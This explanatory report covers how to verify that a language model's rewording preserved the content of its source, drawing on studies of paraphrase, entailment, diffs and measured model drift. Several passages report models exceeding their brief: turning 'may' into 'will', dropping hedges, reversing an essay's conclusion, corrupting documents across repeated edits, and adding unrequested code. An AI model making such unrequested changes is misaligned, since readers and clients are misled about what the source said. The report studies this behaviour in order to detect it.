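# Checking whether a model's rewrite changed the content of its source, and why faithful rewording gets flagged

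## When does a rewritten text still say the same thing?

People often use language models for routine rewording, such as simplifying a medical abstract, polishing a manuscript, or putting a manual into plainer English. The original text is the source, and the model's version is the rewrite. A verifier must then check that the model changed only what it was allowed to change. The verifier can be a person, a program that aligns the two texts and lists where they differ (a diff), or a language model prompted to compare them and give a verdict (a model judge). It either accepts the rewrite or flags it.

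Suppose the manual for an industrial pump contains this passage:

> The pump may overheat when the ambient temperature exceeds 95 °F. Operators often notice a burning smell first. The warranty does not cover heat damage.

A model could return any of these rewrites:

- Reworded only: "At ambient temperatures above 95 °F, the pump may get too hot. Often the first thing operators notice is a burning smell. Heat damage falls outside the warranty."
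- Reworded, with a term defined and a unit converted: "At ambient temperatures (the temperature of the air around the machine) above 35 °C, the pump may get too hot. Often the first thing operators notice is a burning smell. Heat damage falls outside the warranty."
- Reworded and strengthened: "At ambient temperatures above 95 °F, the pump will get too hot. Often the first thing operators notice is a burning smell. Heat damage falls outside the warranty."
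- Reworded and shortened: "At ambient temperatures above 95 °F, the pump may get too hot. Often the first thing operators notice is a burning smell."

Suppose the person who requested the rewrite asked for the definition and the metric units, but nobody asked the model to use the word "will" or drop the warranty.

### Meaning and permission

Whether the meaning changed is one question. Whether the person who ordered the rewrite permitted the change is another, and the two are easy to run together. A permitted edit is any change that this person asked for or would accept, whether or not it alters the meaning. Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

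| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | The plain rewording | A number or technical term swapped for an exact equivalent, against instructions to leave it alone |
| Meaning changed | The definition the client asked for | "May" turned into "will"; the warranty sentence dropped |

Unauthorised drift, a change in content that nobody permitted, appears only in the bottom right cell. A verifier that checks for any change in meaning will flag the whole bottom row, including the requested definition.

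The top right cell may look contrived, but people do give instructions that create it. For the experiments in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), researchers told a model to paraphrase English sentences while keeping proper nouns, numbers and technical terms exactly as they appeared. Under that instruction "35 °C" is a fault, although 95 °F and 35 °C are the same temperature and the claim about the pump has not moved. The model has broken a rule without causing any drift. (Had the source read 90 °F, a model that rounded the conversion to 32 °C would also have lowered the threshold by about a fifth of a degree, and that is a change of content, if a small one.)

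It is also common for a rewrite to be allowed to change the content. Plain-language summaries of biomedical research often add explanations that lay readers need and the original abstract lacks; *PlainQAFact* (2025) has a separate test for summaries made up only of such sentences. The changes allowed in medical records can go further. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) sorts clinicians' clinical edits to draft notes into five kinds: correcting an error, adding something the draft left out, cutting what is not essential, replacing a vague term with a specific one ("antibiotics" with "vancomycin"), and raising or lowering the certainty of a statement. A clinician who has examined the patient may change a statement's certainty, but a model told to tidy the prose should not, as happened when "may" became "will" in the pump manual.

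Some evaluation schemes don't separate requested changes from unrequested ones. *ReLay* (2026), a study of personalised plain-language summaries, uses a model judge to label each claim in a summary as a "simplification" or an "expansion" of the abstract. "Expansion" covers stronger wording as well as added background, so the requested definition and the unrequested "will" would get the same label. That is a reasonable first sort if the aim is to find everything that goes beyond the abstract, but the labels don't show which additions were permitted.

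Whether a rewrite may drop a sentence depends on what the client asked for. Dropping the source's warranty sentence was fine if the client wanted a short safety notice, but not if the client wanted the same passage in simpler English. The source and the rewrite would be the same two texts in either case, so comparing them more carefully would not settle whether the cut was allowed. The verifier also needs information about which edits were permitted, and whatever it receives is called the brief. A brief is incomplete when it leaves out some permitted edits, and even a careful verifier can then report a requested change as unauthorised.

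A complete brief is hard to write, partly because requests don't fully specify what they allow. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) uses a model to break each edit request into requirements, each with a target and a change. "Make it shorter" yields one requirement and permits some cutting, but doesn't specify whether the warranty can be removed.

### Entailment and commitment

To judge whether meaning has changed, researchers usually start from entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment may hold in one direction but not the other. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the reverse fails because the dog might be a poodle. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, treats these sentences as nearly equivalent in many settings, since a listener can usually work out which animal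 the speaker means. On the strict reading, though, two texts have the same content only if each entails the other.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) describes a practical test for this: finding a situation that fits the source but not the rewrite. The test doesn't require knowing which situation actually holds. For the strengthened passage, one such situation is a pump that runs all afternoon at 100 °F and stays cool. This is consistent with "may get too hot" but contradicts "will get too hot", so the source does not entail the rewrite.

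The shortened passage passes this test because everything left in it follows from the source. Running the test in reverse catches the omission, because a warranty that covers heat damage would fit the shortened rewrite but contradict the source. A check for consistency is therefore weaker than a check for sameness. *TRUE* (2022), a large comparison of automatic consistency checks, notes in passing that a subset of a source can be factually consistent with it without being a paraphrase of it. A verifier that checks only whether the source supports the rewrite will miss the deleted warranty sentence.

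A claim added in a rewrite can lack support in the source without contradicting it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write R ⊨ c when a reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. R ⊭ c means only that R does not support c. The pump manual neither contains the definition of ambient temperature nor conflicts with it, so the definition is unsupported but not contradicted. It fails a strict rule that every claim must follow from the source, even though it is true and was requested.

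The change from "may" to "will" keeps the sentence's topic and alters only its commitment, which is how much it claims: its certainty, frequency, scope and precision. Kaliutau's examples include "often" becoming "always", "some streams" becoming "all streams", and a mineral sample with "roughly 1.5 percent water" becoming one with "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the first description of the sample is accurate and the second is false.

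Small edits can matter a good deal to the reader. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a radiology report. The radiologist had described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone as possibly due to chronic lung disease, among other diagnoses. A model's paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease. The patient may well have had the disease, but a rewrite can be true and still claim more than its source did. Belem and colleagues therefore treat expressed certainty separately from factual truth. In their study, models changed the expressed certainty without being asked to in 12.5 to 75.3 percent of outputs, depending on the model and the task.

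### Paraphrase as near-equivalence

Few everyday paraphrases would count as saying the same thing as their source if the two texts had to entail each other and the paraphrase had to preserve every commitment in the source. People who study writing and language have mostly used a looser standard.

In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, who studied how students and professionals revise, divided revisions into surface changes and text-base changes. Guislain (1988) writes in *Revision*, a review of that research, that surface changes "do not bring new information to a text or remove old information". They include paraphrases as well as formal corrections, such as those to spelling and punctuation. Text-base changes add or delete content. Faigley and Witte called them macrostructure changes if they would alter a summary of the text, and microstructure changes if they would not.

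Paraphrase and both kinds of content change can all involve additions, deletions and substitutions, so the type of operation does not show whether content has changed. Deleting a redundant word is a surface change, whereas deleting the warranty sentence is a text-base change. The latter is probably only a microstructure change, since a one-line summary of the passage ("the pump can overheat in hot weather") would stay the same. A verifier that compared only the gist would therefore miss the deletion.

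The scheme has two gaps when used to check rewrites. Guislain's copy of the diagram lists modality (the grammar of "may", "must" and "will") under formal changes, along with tense and number, so the pump's new "will" would be grouped with a corrected spelling. The scheme also has no category for permission. It didn't need one, because writers revising their own drafts don't need anyone's permission.

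Bhagat and Hovy (2013) observe in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that linguists accept approximate equivalence, although logicians may insist on exact equivalence. They propose the term "quasi-paraphrase" for sentences that convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and list 25 operations that produce them. Some are safe, such as replacing "bought" with "acquired", but others allow larger changes in meaning. Bhagat and Hovy accept "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as a quasi-paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", and "about 25" soldiers killed for "at least 23". They also accept a school's statement that its buses "seat" 40 students as a quasi-paraphrase of one that the buses "might accommodate" 40.

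The pump's "will" passes by that standard but fails by Kaliutau's. Neither standard is mistaken, since they serve different purposes. Bhagat and Hovy had in mind programs for tasks such as answering questions or extracting information, which need to recognise that two sentences concern the same event. A lost "might" doesn't matter for that job, but someone certifying a rewritten safety manual needs to check for it. Bhagat and Hovy concluded that the usefulness of a paraphrase probably depends on the application.

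For nearly every operation on the list, Bhagat and Hovy also applied the change to ten sentences and had two annotators judge whether each result was a paraphrase. The annotators accepted 95 percent of synonym substitutions and 80 percent of modal verb changes, but only 30 percent of swaps between a device and the person operating it ("the pilot took off" for "the plane took off"). Each figure rests on twenty judgements, so changing one judgement moves it by five points, and small differences mean little. Still, modal verb changes scored surprisingly close to changes from active to passive voice (85 percent), which Bhagat and Hovy describe as often the most strictly meaning-preserving change.

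They also found that 32 percent of the changes in a sample from a Microsoft collection of paraphrases depended on knowledge from outside the text. For example, a verifier could not confirm from the sentences alone that "the government declared victory" and "Bush declared victory" describe the same event.

Human judges also disagree about where to draw the line. Bhagat and Hovy's annotators reached a kappa of 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Belem and colleagues showed people pairs of texts and asked which expressed more certainty, agreement was far lower, about 0.25 on a comparable measure called Krippendorff's alpha. Valjakka and colleagues had two annotators judge whether answers to factual questions contained errors, and agreement was 0.81. The tasks and rating scales differed, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but they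 suggest that people find it much easier to agree that a statement is false than that one sentence expresses slightly more certainty than another. Some of what looks like verifier error will be disagreement about such small differences in certainty.

### False alarms, missed changes and the word "positive"

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it flags a legitimate change as drift, whether that change is a faithful rewording or a permitted change of content. A missed change occurs when it accepts unauthorised drift. Kaliutau calls this "false approval".

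Most papers refer to false positives and false negatives, but researchers disagree about which outcome is the positive one, so the terms can switch meaning from one paper to the next. Valjakka and colleagues give the label 1 to a hallucination, meaning content that is false or lacks support, so a false positive in their results is a false alarm, a sound answer that the checker flagged. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) gives the label 1 to a claim that the source document fully supports, so a false positive there is a missed change, an unsupported claim that the checker let through.

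Both conventions are in current use. *TRUE* aims to detect inconsistent texts, so its "recall" is the share of inconsistent texts that a method catches. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) treats support as the positive outcome, so its "precision" is the share of a model's claims that the data supports. It also measures the model that wrote the text, not the one checking it. A false positive rate of 10 percent can therefore mean that a verifier flags one in ten sound texts or that it passes one in ten bad ones. From here on, this report uses "false alarm" and "missed change" instead of "false positive" and "false negative" because their meaning is the same under both conventions.

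## How often do models change content they were asked only to reword?

Models change content often enough when asked only to reword it that their rewrites need checking, but the available studies don't establish a general rate of drift per edit. Researchers have given models different requests and measured different things, such as the distance between two essays, the content lost from an accounting ledger, or the extra edits in a repaired program. Belem and colleagues came closest, with a rate for unrequested changes in expressed certainty, but that rate varied widely by model and task and covers only one kind of change. A general rate would be useful because, if drift is rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate verifier will be false.

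### Student essays

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an argumentative essay about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students' revisions show roughly how a person would revise the same draft given the same comments.

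Each model received five types of request. Two required new material (finishing an essay from its first paragraph, or expanding on its ideas), so these allowed changes to the content. The other three were for a general revision, a rewrite of similar length, and a revision for grammar. The grammar request matters most here because it allows the least change.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The researchers plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which the essays differed most and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. For general revisions by models, the arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, whichever model did the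 editing.

Grammar edits changed the essays much less. With one embedding model, the shift was 0.010 to 0.013 when the editing model saw only the essay. When it also saw the expert's comments, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. With a second embedding model, the shifts from these two models' grammar edits were about 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for their rewrites of similar length.

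Abdulhai and colleagues' conclusion that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar is stronger than these numbers support. The expert's comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them together with "Revise this essay for grammar" had two conflicting instructions. Some of the extra shift may come from edits that the expert had asked for. Abdulhai and colleagues also describe the similar-length request as a request for minimal edits, but they told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which it could do while rewording every sentence. The students were revising freely, so their arrows don't show how much a careful proofreader would change.

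Individual edits are clearer evidence of changed content. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When Claude revised the text for grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reverses the comparison, drops "perhaps" and adds a condition. The condition could have come from the expert's comments, but the reversal probably didn't, because it makes the student's argument incoherent. Since this example was hand-picked, it shows that such changes happen but not how often.

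The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after revision using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as they differ. The students' revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3, while the models' similar-length rewrites, made with the expert's comments, averaged 0.57 to 0.62. Given the same request, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, mostly by making personal prose impersonal. Much of that is a change of style, and embeddings reflect style as well as content, so the length of an arrow doesn't show how much the content changed.

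(The paper also reports a rise of nearly 70 percent in essays that took no side. That figure comes from a separate experiment in which people had a model generate much of their text, so it doesn't bear on rewording.)

### High similarity scores

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) appear to find the opposite. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all much older models, rewrite texts from seven collections that included Reddit stories, abstracts of computer science papers and speeches from the US Congress. They used everyday requests, such as "Rephrase the following text" or a request to polish it without changing its meaning. They then compared the embeddings of each source and its rewrite, which are lists of numbers representing the texts. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction,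 was above 0.95 in 87 percent of cases. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the journal version, sums up the result as more uniform style "without changing the overall meaning".

Both results can hold, because even a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves room for the kind of shift that Abdulhai and colleagues found alarming. If two embeddings each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so they are about 0.32 apart. On the plots of the student essays, that is a large shift, close to what the similar-length rewrites produced. The comparison is only rough, since the two teams used different embedding models and flattening embeddings onto a plot can only shorten distances.

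A high score for a whole text also doesn't rule out a changed claim inside it. An essay makes dozens of claims, and losing one "perhaps" should barely change its embedding. Sourati and colleagues had no deliberately altered rewrites to compare against, so we can't tell from their scores how an essay with its conclusion reversed would have scored. Four of the authors read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated their similarity at an average of 2.97 out of 3. But the top rating allowed "minor differences" in the information conveyed, and the pump manual with "will" in place of "may" would probably have received it.

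In one sample rewrite, GPT-3.5 dropped a small detail when asked to make a passage more concise while preserving its meaning. In the source, leather bindings hold the narrator's wrists and ankles to a wooden chair. The rewrite kept the bindings and the chair but left out the wrists and ankles. Most readers would accept that cut in a story, but someone checking a witness statement might not.

Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity between texts, which fits with the models' arrows all pointing the same way. Part of the shift in the student essays is therefore probably style rather than content. Some content probably also changed despite the high similarity scores, but neither team counted the claims that changed.

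### Editing there and back

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured lost content more directly. Their test, DELEGATE-52, relies on edits that a second edit can undo. One round trip works like this:

1. The model receives a document and an instruction. For a non-profit's accounting ledger, the instruction might be to split it into separate files by type of expense.
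2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and the inverse instruction, which is to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger. Perfect work would have restored it, so any difference in content is an error.

The model M turns the source s into t = M(s; x→) under the forward instruction x→, then turns t into ŝ = M(t; x←) under the inverse instruction x←. The score is sim(s, ŝ), a similarity between 0 and 1. Because a round trip should reproduce the source, Laban and colleagues could run ten in a row (20 interactions) and compare the document with the original after each round trip.

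The forward edit can change the document in any way, as long as the reverse edit restores the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for the intermediate files or list the changes the model was allowed to make. This avoids the problem of an incomplete brief, at least for edits that have an inverse, such as converting the temperature in the pump manual to Celsius and back. A source temperature of 95 °F would come back unchanged, but 90 °F would be rounded to 32 °C and come back as 89.6 °F.

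The comparison in step 3 has to ignore harmless differences, so Laban and colleagues wrote a separate parser for each kind of document. The recipe parser breaks a recipe into ingredients (with names, quantities and units), steps and tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredient list has no effect.

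Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on real documents from 52 domains, including Python code, accounting, crystallography, music notation and fiction. Most documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the models also received other files on the same topic that they didn't need. These are the average scores for five of the models, out of 100, together with the share of runs in which at least one round trip cost 10 points or more:

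| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

By the end, the three strongest models had lost about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. The losses didn't accumulate evenly, so dividing 25 percent by the 20 edits would give a misleading rate of drift per edit. Large drops accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, and nearly half of GPT 5.4's runs had no large drops. Many round trips restored the document almost perfectly before one destroyed a good part of it, so spot-checking a few edits could easily miss the damage.

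Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors into it. Counting ledger entries or recipe steps would not reveal those errors.

GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but at 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its usual score from 71.5 to 77.8. Four models did slightly worse when given tools for running code and editing files, though the setup was basic. Python was by far the easiest domain, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored that high in only 11 of the 52 domains.

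Microsoft's later post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says commercial systems can reduce the losses by verifying their own work. The figures also date from early 2026. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, released 16 months apart, scored 14.7 and 71.5. Newer models have since replaced all three leaders, and if progress continued at a similar pace, the best current models lose well under 25 percent.

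A bigger limitation is that DELEGATE-52 leaves out ordinary rewording. A request to improve the writing style has many acceptable results and no unique inverse, so it can't be tested with a round trip. The tasks are mostly more demanding edits, such as splitting, merging, sorting and converting, and Laban and colleagues found that edits which restructure a whole document did more damage than local ones. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models can damage content during demanding edits, but weaker evidence about what happens when they are asked only to put a page into plainer English.

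Models seem to preserve content much better when they only have to pass it along faithfully. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models relayed information through six successive steps, re-encoding it each time under instructions to stay faithful. At the end, recall on questions about the content was still at least 0.973, though a lost hedge would lower recall only if one of the questions depended on it. The paper attributes the contrast with studies like DELEGATE-52 to the task, since models in those studies had to transform the content at each step. Rewording falls somewhere between the two tasks, because the content should stay fixed, as in a relay, but the model has to rebuild the sentences.

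### Cheaper measures of lost content

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general-purpose measure could have replaced them. They rescored 9,851 finished round trips using character and word overlap, embedding similarity, and model judges. They then compared the resulting rankings with those from the parsers, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put everything in the same order.

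GPT 5.4 as a judge did best, with a correlation of 0.63. Many of those cases were easy, however, because the returned document was far too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 cases in which its length was within 20 percent of the original's, the judge's correlation fell to 0.47 and the overlap measures came out at about 0.40. Squaring 0.47 gives 0.22, which is the basis for the claim that no general measure captured more than 25 percent of the variation in the parsers' scores. (On the full sample, the same calculation gives about 40 percent for the judge.)

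Overlap measures tended to score a document too low when a model had changed its surface but kept its content, which causes false alarms. Embeddings and model judges tended to score damaged documents too high because they still looked like the original, which leads to missed changes. That is a reason to be careful with the 87 percent from Sourati and colleagues, whose main measure was an embedding. These comparisons take the parsers as the standard, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that any content a parser overlooks goes unmeasured. Still, a program that reads quantities is easier to trust for detecting a changed quantity in a recipe than an overall similarity score.

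### Unneeded edits in code

The exact amount a model needed to change is rarely known for prose, but it can be known for code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to repair them. Undoing the inserted bugs was a known, tiny repair that meant changing a single token in half the cases.

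A model's excess editing is the number of tokens it changed minus the number the known repair required, as a share of the function's length. Among repairs that passed the tests, the excess averaged 0.195 when the request ended "Fix and complete my function", so the models made unnecessary edits amounting to about a fifth of the function. In one example, GPT-5.4 had a one-line error to correct, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them for checking and cleaning the input.

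Zhu and colleagues then added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average excess fell by a third, to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired successfully rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, one of the heaviest over-editors, fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already had a low excess, barely changed. More reasoning and larger models did not reliably reduce the excess. Further training worked better. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for good results, and reduced the excess to 0.050 on kinds of bug that the model had not seen in training.

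The plain request is a slightly unfair test, since "complete" could be read as an invitation to add things. The extra clause may have helped so much partly because it clarified what the models were allowed to do. It's reasonable to expect a similar clause to help with prose, but the effect may not be the same size. Programmers can run tests to check whether a function still works, but there is no equivalent test for a paragraph.

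An excess edit isn't necessarily drift, either. Most of the added code in the GPT-5.4 example might never affect a result, just as rewording a sentence can leave its claim unchanged. A large edit may also be necessary. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 successful repairs with a high excess. Of the cases that could be decided, 82 percent contained edits that the repair didn't need, and the rest were valid fixes that used a different approach. A verifier that flagged every large edit as unnecessary would have been wrong in more than one in six of these cases, even though the smallest correct change was known in advance.

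## What can a word-by-word comparison detect?

A diff lists every difference between two texts, so it will show any word that a model changed, but not whether the change matters. The amount of changed text is a poor guide to that, because a single changed word can introduce a serious error and a faithful rewording may replace most of the words in a sentence.

### How a diff works

A basic diff program does three things:

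1. It splits both texts into units, such as words, lines or sentences.
2. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of units that occurs in both texts in the same order. The units don't have to be next to each other.
3. It lists everything else. Leftover units in the source are deletions and leftover units in the rewrite are insertions. A deletion and an insertion at the same point make a replacement.

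Take a sentence about a drug and two rewrites of it:

- Source: "The drug may reduce relapse in some adults."
- Rewrite A: "Relapse may be rarer for some adults who take the drug."
- Rewrite B: "The drug will reduce relapse in some adults."

Rewrite A keeps the claim in new words, though a strict reader might object that it makes the drug's causal role less explicit. Rewrite B turns a possibility into a certainty.

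The program finds the longest common subsequence by filling in a table. The entry L(i, j) is the length of the longest subsequence shared by the first i words of the source and the first j words of the rewrite. If word i of the source is the same as word j of the rewrite, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If not, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The last entry gives the length for the full texts, and tracing back through the table from that entry recovers the words.

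Ignoring capitals, the source and rewrite A share only three words in the same order: "may", "some" and "adults". The diff replaces "The drug" with "Relapse" and "reduce relapse in" with "be rarer for", then inserts "who take the drug". For rewrite B, it replaces "may" with "will" and keeps the other seven words.

A common similarity score is 2M/(L₁ + L₂), where M is the length of the common subsequence and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two texts. It runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical texts).

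- Rewrite A: 2 × 3 / (8 + 11) = 0.32
- Rewrite B: 2 × 7 / (8 + 8) = 0.875

No threshold gets both rewrites right. Any threshold between 0.32 and 0.875 accepts the altered claim and rejects the faithful one, while a lower threshold accepts both and a higher one rejects both. Ignoring word order raises rewrite A's score to 0.63, because it reuses six of the source's words, but that is still well below rewrite B's score.

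Other measures based on diffs have the same problem. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses a word edit rate, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the original. The rate is 112.5 percent for rewrite A and 12.5 percent for rewrite B. The paper doesn't treat a low rate as better, because a good revision may rewrite much of a document.

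The list of changes can also mislead, because two texts may have more than one longest common subsequence. "Relapse", "some" and "adults" also occur in the same order in the source and rewrite A. A program that picks this subsequence will list "may" as deleted in one place and inserted in another. Someone skimming the deletions for lost hedges would see "may" there, although rewrite A still contains it.

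Programs also differ in how they match. Python's standard *difflib* module finds the longest unbroken run of matching units, then searches on either side of it. Given the source first and rewrite A second, it matches "the drug". Because that phrase starts one sentence and ends the other, nothing else can be matched, and the score is 0.21. With the texts in the opposite order, it matches "some adults" first and the score is 0.32. According to the module's documentation, the order can matter. A threshold chosen with one program may therefore not suit another.

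### Moved text and the choice of unit

A basic diff can't recognise a move, because a common subsequence has to keep its order. It lists "the drug" in rewrite A as both deleted and inserted, and it would do the same to a paragraph that a model had moved up a page unchanged. *Metag* (2026), a dataset of changes made to research papers after submission, includes moved content in its definition of a diff, but its program labels each edit only as an insertion, a deletion or a replacement.

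Programmers have tried to detect moved blocks of code. In a patch for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, Beller explains that checking a few neighbouring lines is unreliable because repeated lines can produce false matches. The patch looks for the largest moved block instead. Moved prose is harder to detect because a model that moves a sentence will often reword it too.

*WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) handles both changes. The dataset follows individual sentences through the revision history of 2.75 million French Wikipedia articles. After an ordinary diff, the program pairs old and new sentences that occupy the same place and look similar. It then searches the whole page for matches among the remaining sentences and records these as moves. It treats any sentences still unmatched as deletions or additions.

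Two sentences count as the same sentence if their distance, 1 − 2M/(L₁ + L₂), is at most 0.5. This distance is one minus the earlier similarity score, calculated on characters with a matching method like that of *difflib*. In the drug example, rewrite B has a distance of 0.08, so the program would record "will" as a small update to an existing sentence. Rewrite A has a distance of 0.59, so the program would record one sentence deleted and another added. Joubert built the dataset to study who changes what on Wikipedia, and an "update" there doesn't mean that the change was acceptable. But a verifier that used the same rule to look for lost and invented sentences would raise a false alarm on A and pass B. Joubert has not yet calibrated the 0.5 threshold against human judgements.

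The program also matches each sentence with at most one sentence in the other version. It therefore records a split sentence as an update and an addition, and two merged sentences as an update and a deletion. People often ask for rewrites in plainer English, and splitting long sentences is an obvious way to produce them, so this matching could create many spurious additions.

No choice of unit avoids these problems. If the unit is the sentence and only identical sentences match, rewrites A and B look the same, with one sentence replaced in each. Comparing words gives a more precise list, which helps a reader find the "will", but the list for A is much longer. In *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on text revision, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) favour smaller units for working out why an editor made a change, since a large unit can mix edits with different purposes. They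 also warn that mistakes in splitting or aligning the texts carry through to every later step, and that matching strings often misses paraphrased substitutions and moved text.

Aligning large units before comparing small ones can help with long documents. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (2026) compares two versions of a requirements document section by section, because engineers navigate by section. For each section of the new version, the program searches the old one for the most relevant content, since headings and numbers may have changed. A verifier that searched only in this direction could overlook a section missing from the new version, so it would also need to check the old version against the new one.

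### Same words, different meaning

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is an early dataset built around the weakness of word overlap. It contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but only some of the pairs are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. A diff detects the change of order, but it still scores the reversed journey as closer to the first sentence (0.67) than the faithful "Flights to Florida from NYC" (0.55).

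Zhang and colleagues made many of the pairs by having a program swap words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names. They made others by translating sentences into German and back, which usually preserved the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and individual judgements matched the majority 92 to 95 percent of the time, so most pairs were easy for human readers.

PAWS pairs were hard for the models of the time. After training on an existing collection of question pairs from the website Quora, BERT, a language model from 2018, was over 90 percent accurate on that collection but only 33 percent accurate on PAWS pairs made from the same kind of question. It had learned to treat questions with identical words as paraphrases, because about 80 percent of such pairs in the Quora collection were. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on PAWS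 to 85 percent. A simpler model that ignored word order failed to learn from the same pairs.

*TRUE* later tested a plain word-overlap score on PAWS. It scored 51.1, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, while the best methods based on entailment or question answering scored 86 to 90. Word overlap did much better, at 86.4, on a set of chatbot replies in which unsupported replies happened to share far fewer words with their sources. Overlap can detect a text that differs a lot from its source, but it is much worse at detecting a small change in a text that otherwise stays close.

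### Numbers, names and other protected items

A more targeted check looks only at items that a rewrite should rarely alter, such as numbers, names, dates and quotations. A program extracts these from the source, searches for each one in the rewrite, and ignores the wording around them.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran such a check on 91,953 rewritten abstracts. They were mainly studying software that detects AI-written text, and wanted to know whether the rewrites they were testing it on had kept their content. Twenty-three model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba had each rewritten 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

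The program collected the numerals in each abstract and calculated the share that reappeared in the rewrite. From "CO2 levels rose by 3.5% across 1,200 sites in 2020", for example, it collected 3.5%, 1200 and 2020. It also calculated this share for capitalised terms of at least three characters, as a rough stand-in for names. The average share of numerals retained ranged from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer. For capitalised terms, it ranged from 0.704 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.870 for Qwen2.5.

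The numeral scores are too high because about a third of the abstracts contained no numerals, and the program gave their rewrites a perfect score. Leaving out those abstracts lowers the range to roughly 0.63 to 0.86. The median was 1 for every model version, but a model could reach that by keeping every numeral in only about a quarter of the abstracts that had any.

The program accepts only exact matches, so some items it reports missing are not errors. If a model writes 0.37 as 37%, the program counts the number as lost. It would also count the pump manual's 95 °F as lost after the model converted it to 35 °C, as the client had asked.

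Many of the losses were probably real, though. Each model first condensed the abstract into bullet points and then wrote a new abstract from those points alone, so a number left out of the bullet points was unlikely to reappear. This procedure is likely to lose more content than ordinary rewording, so the scores don't show how often models lose numbers when they reword a text directly. They also don't show how many of the missing items were false alarms.

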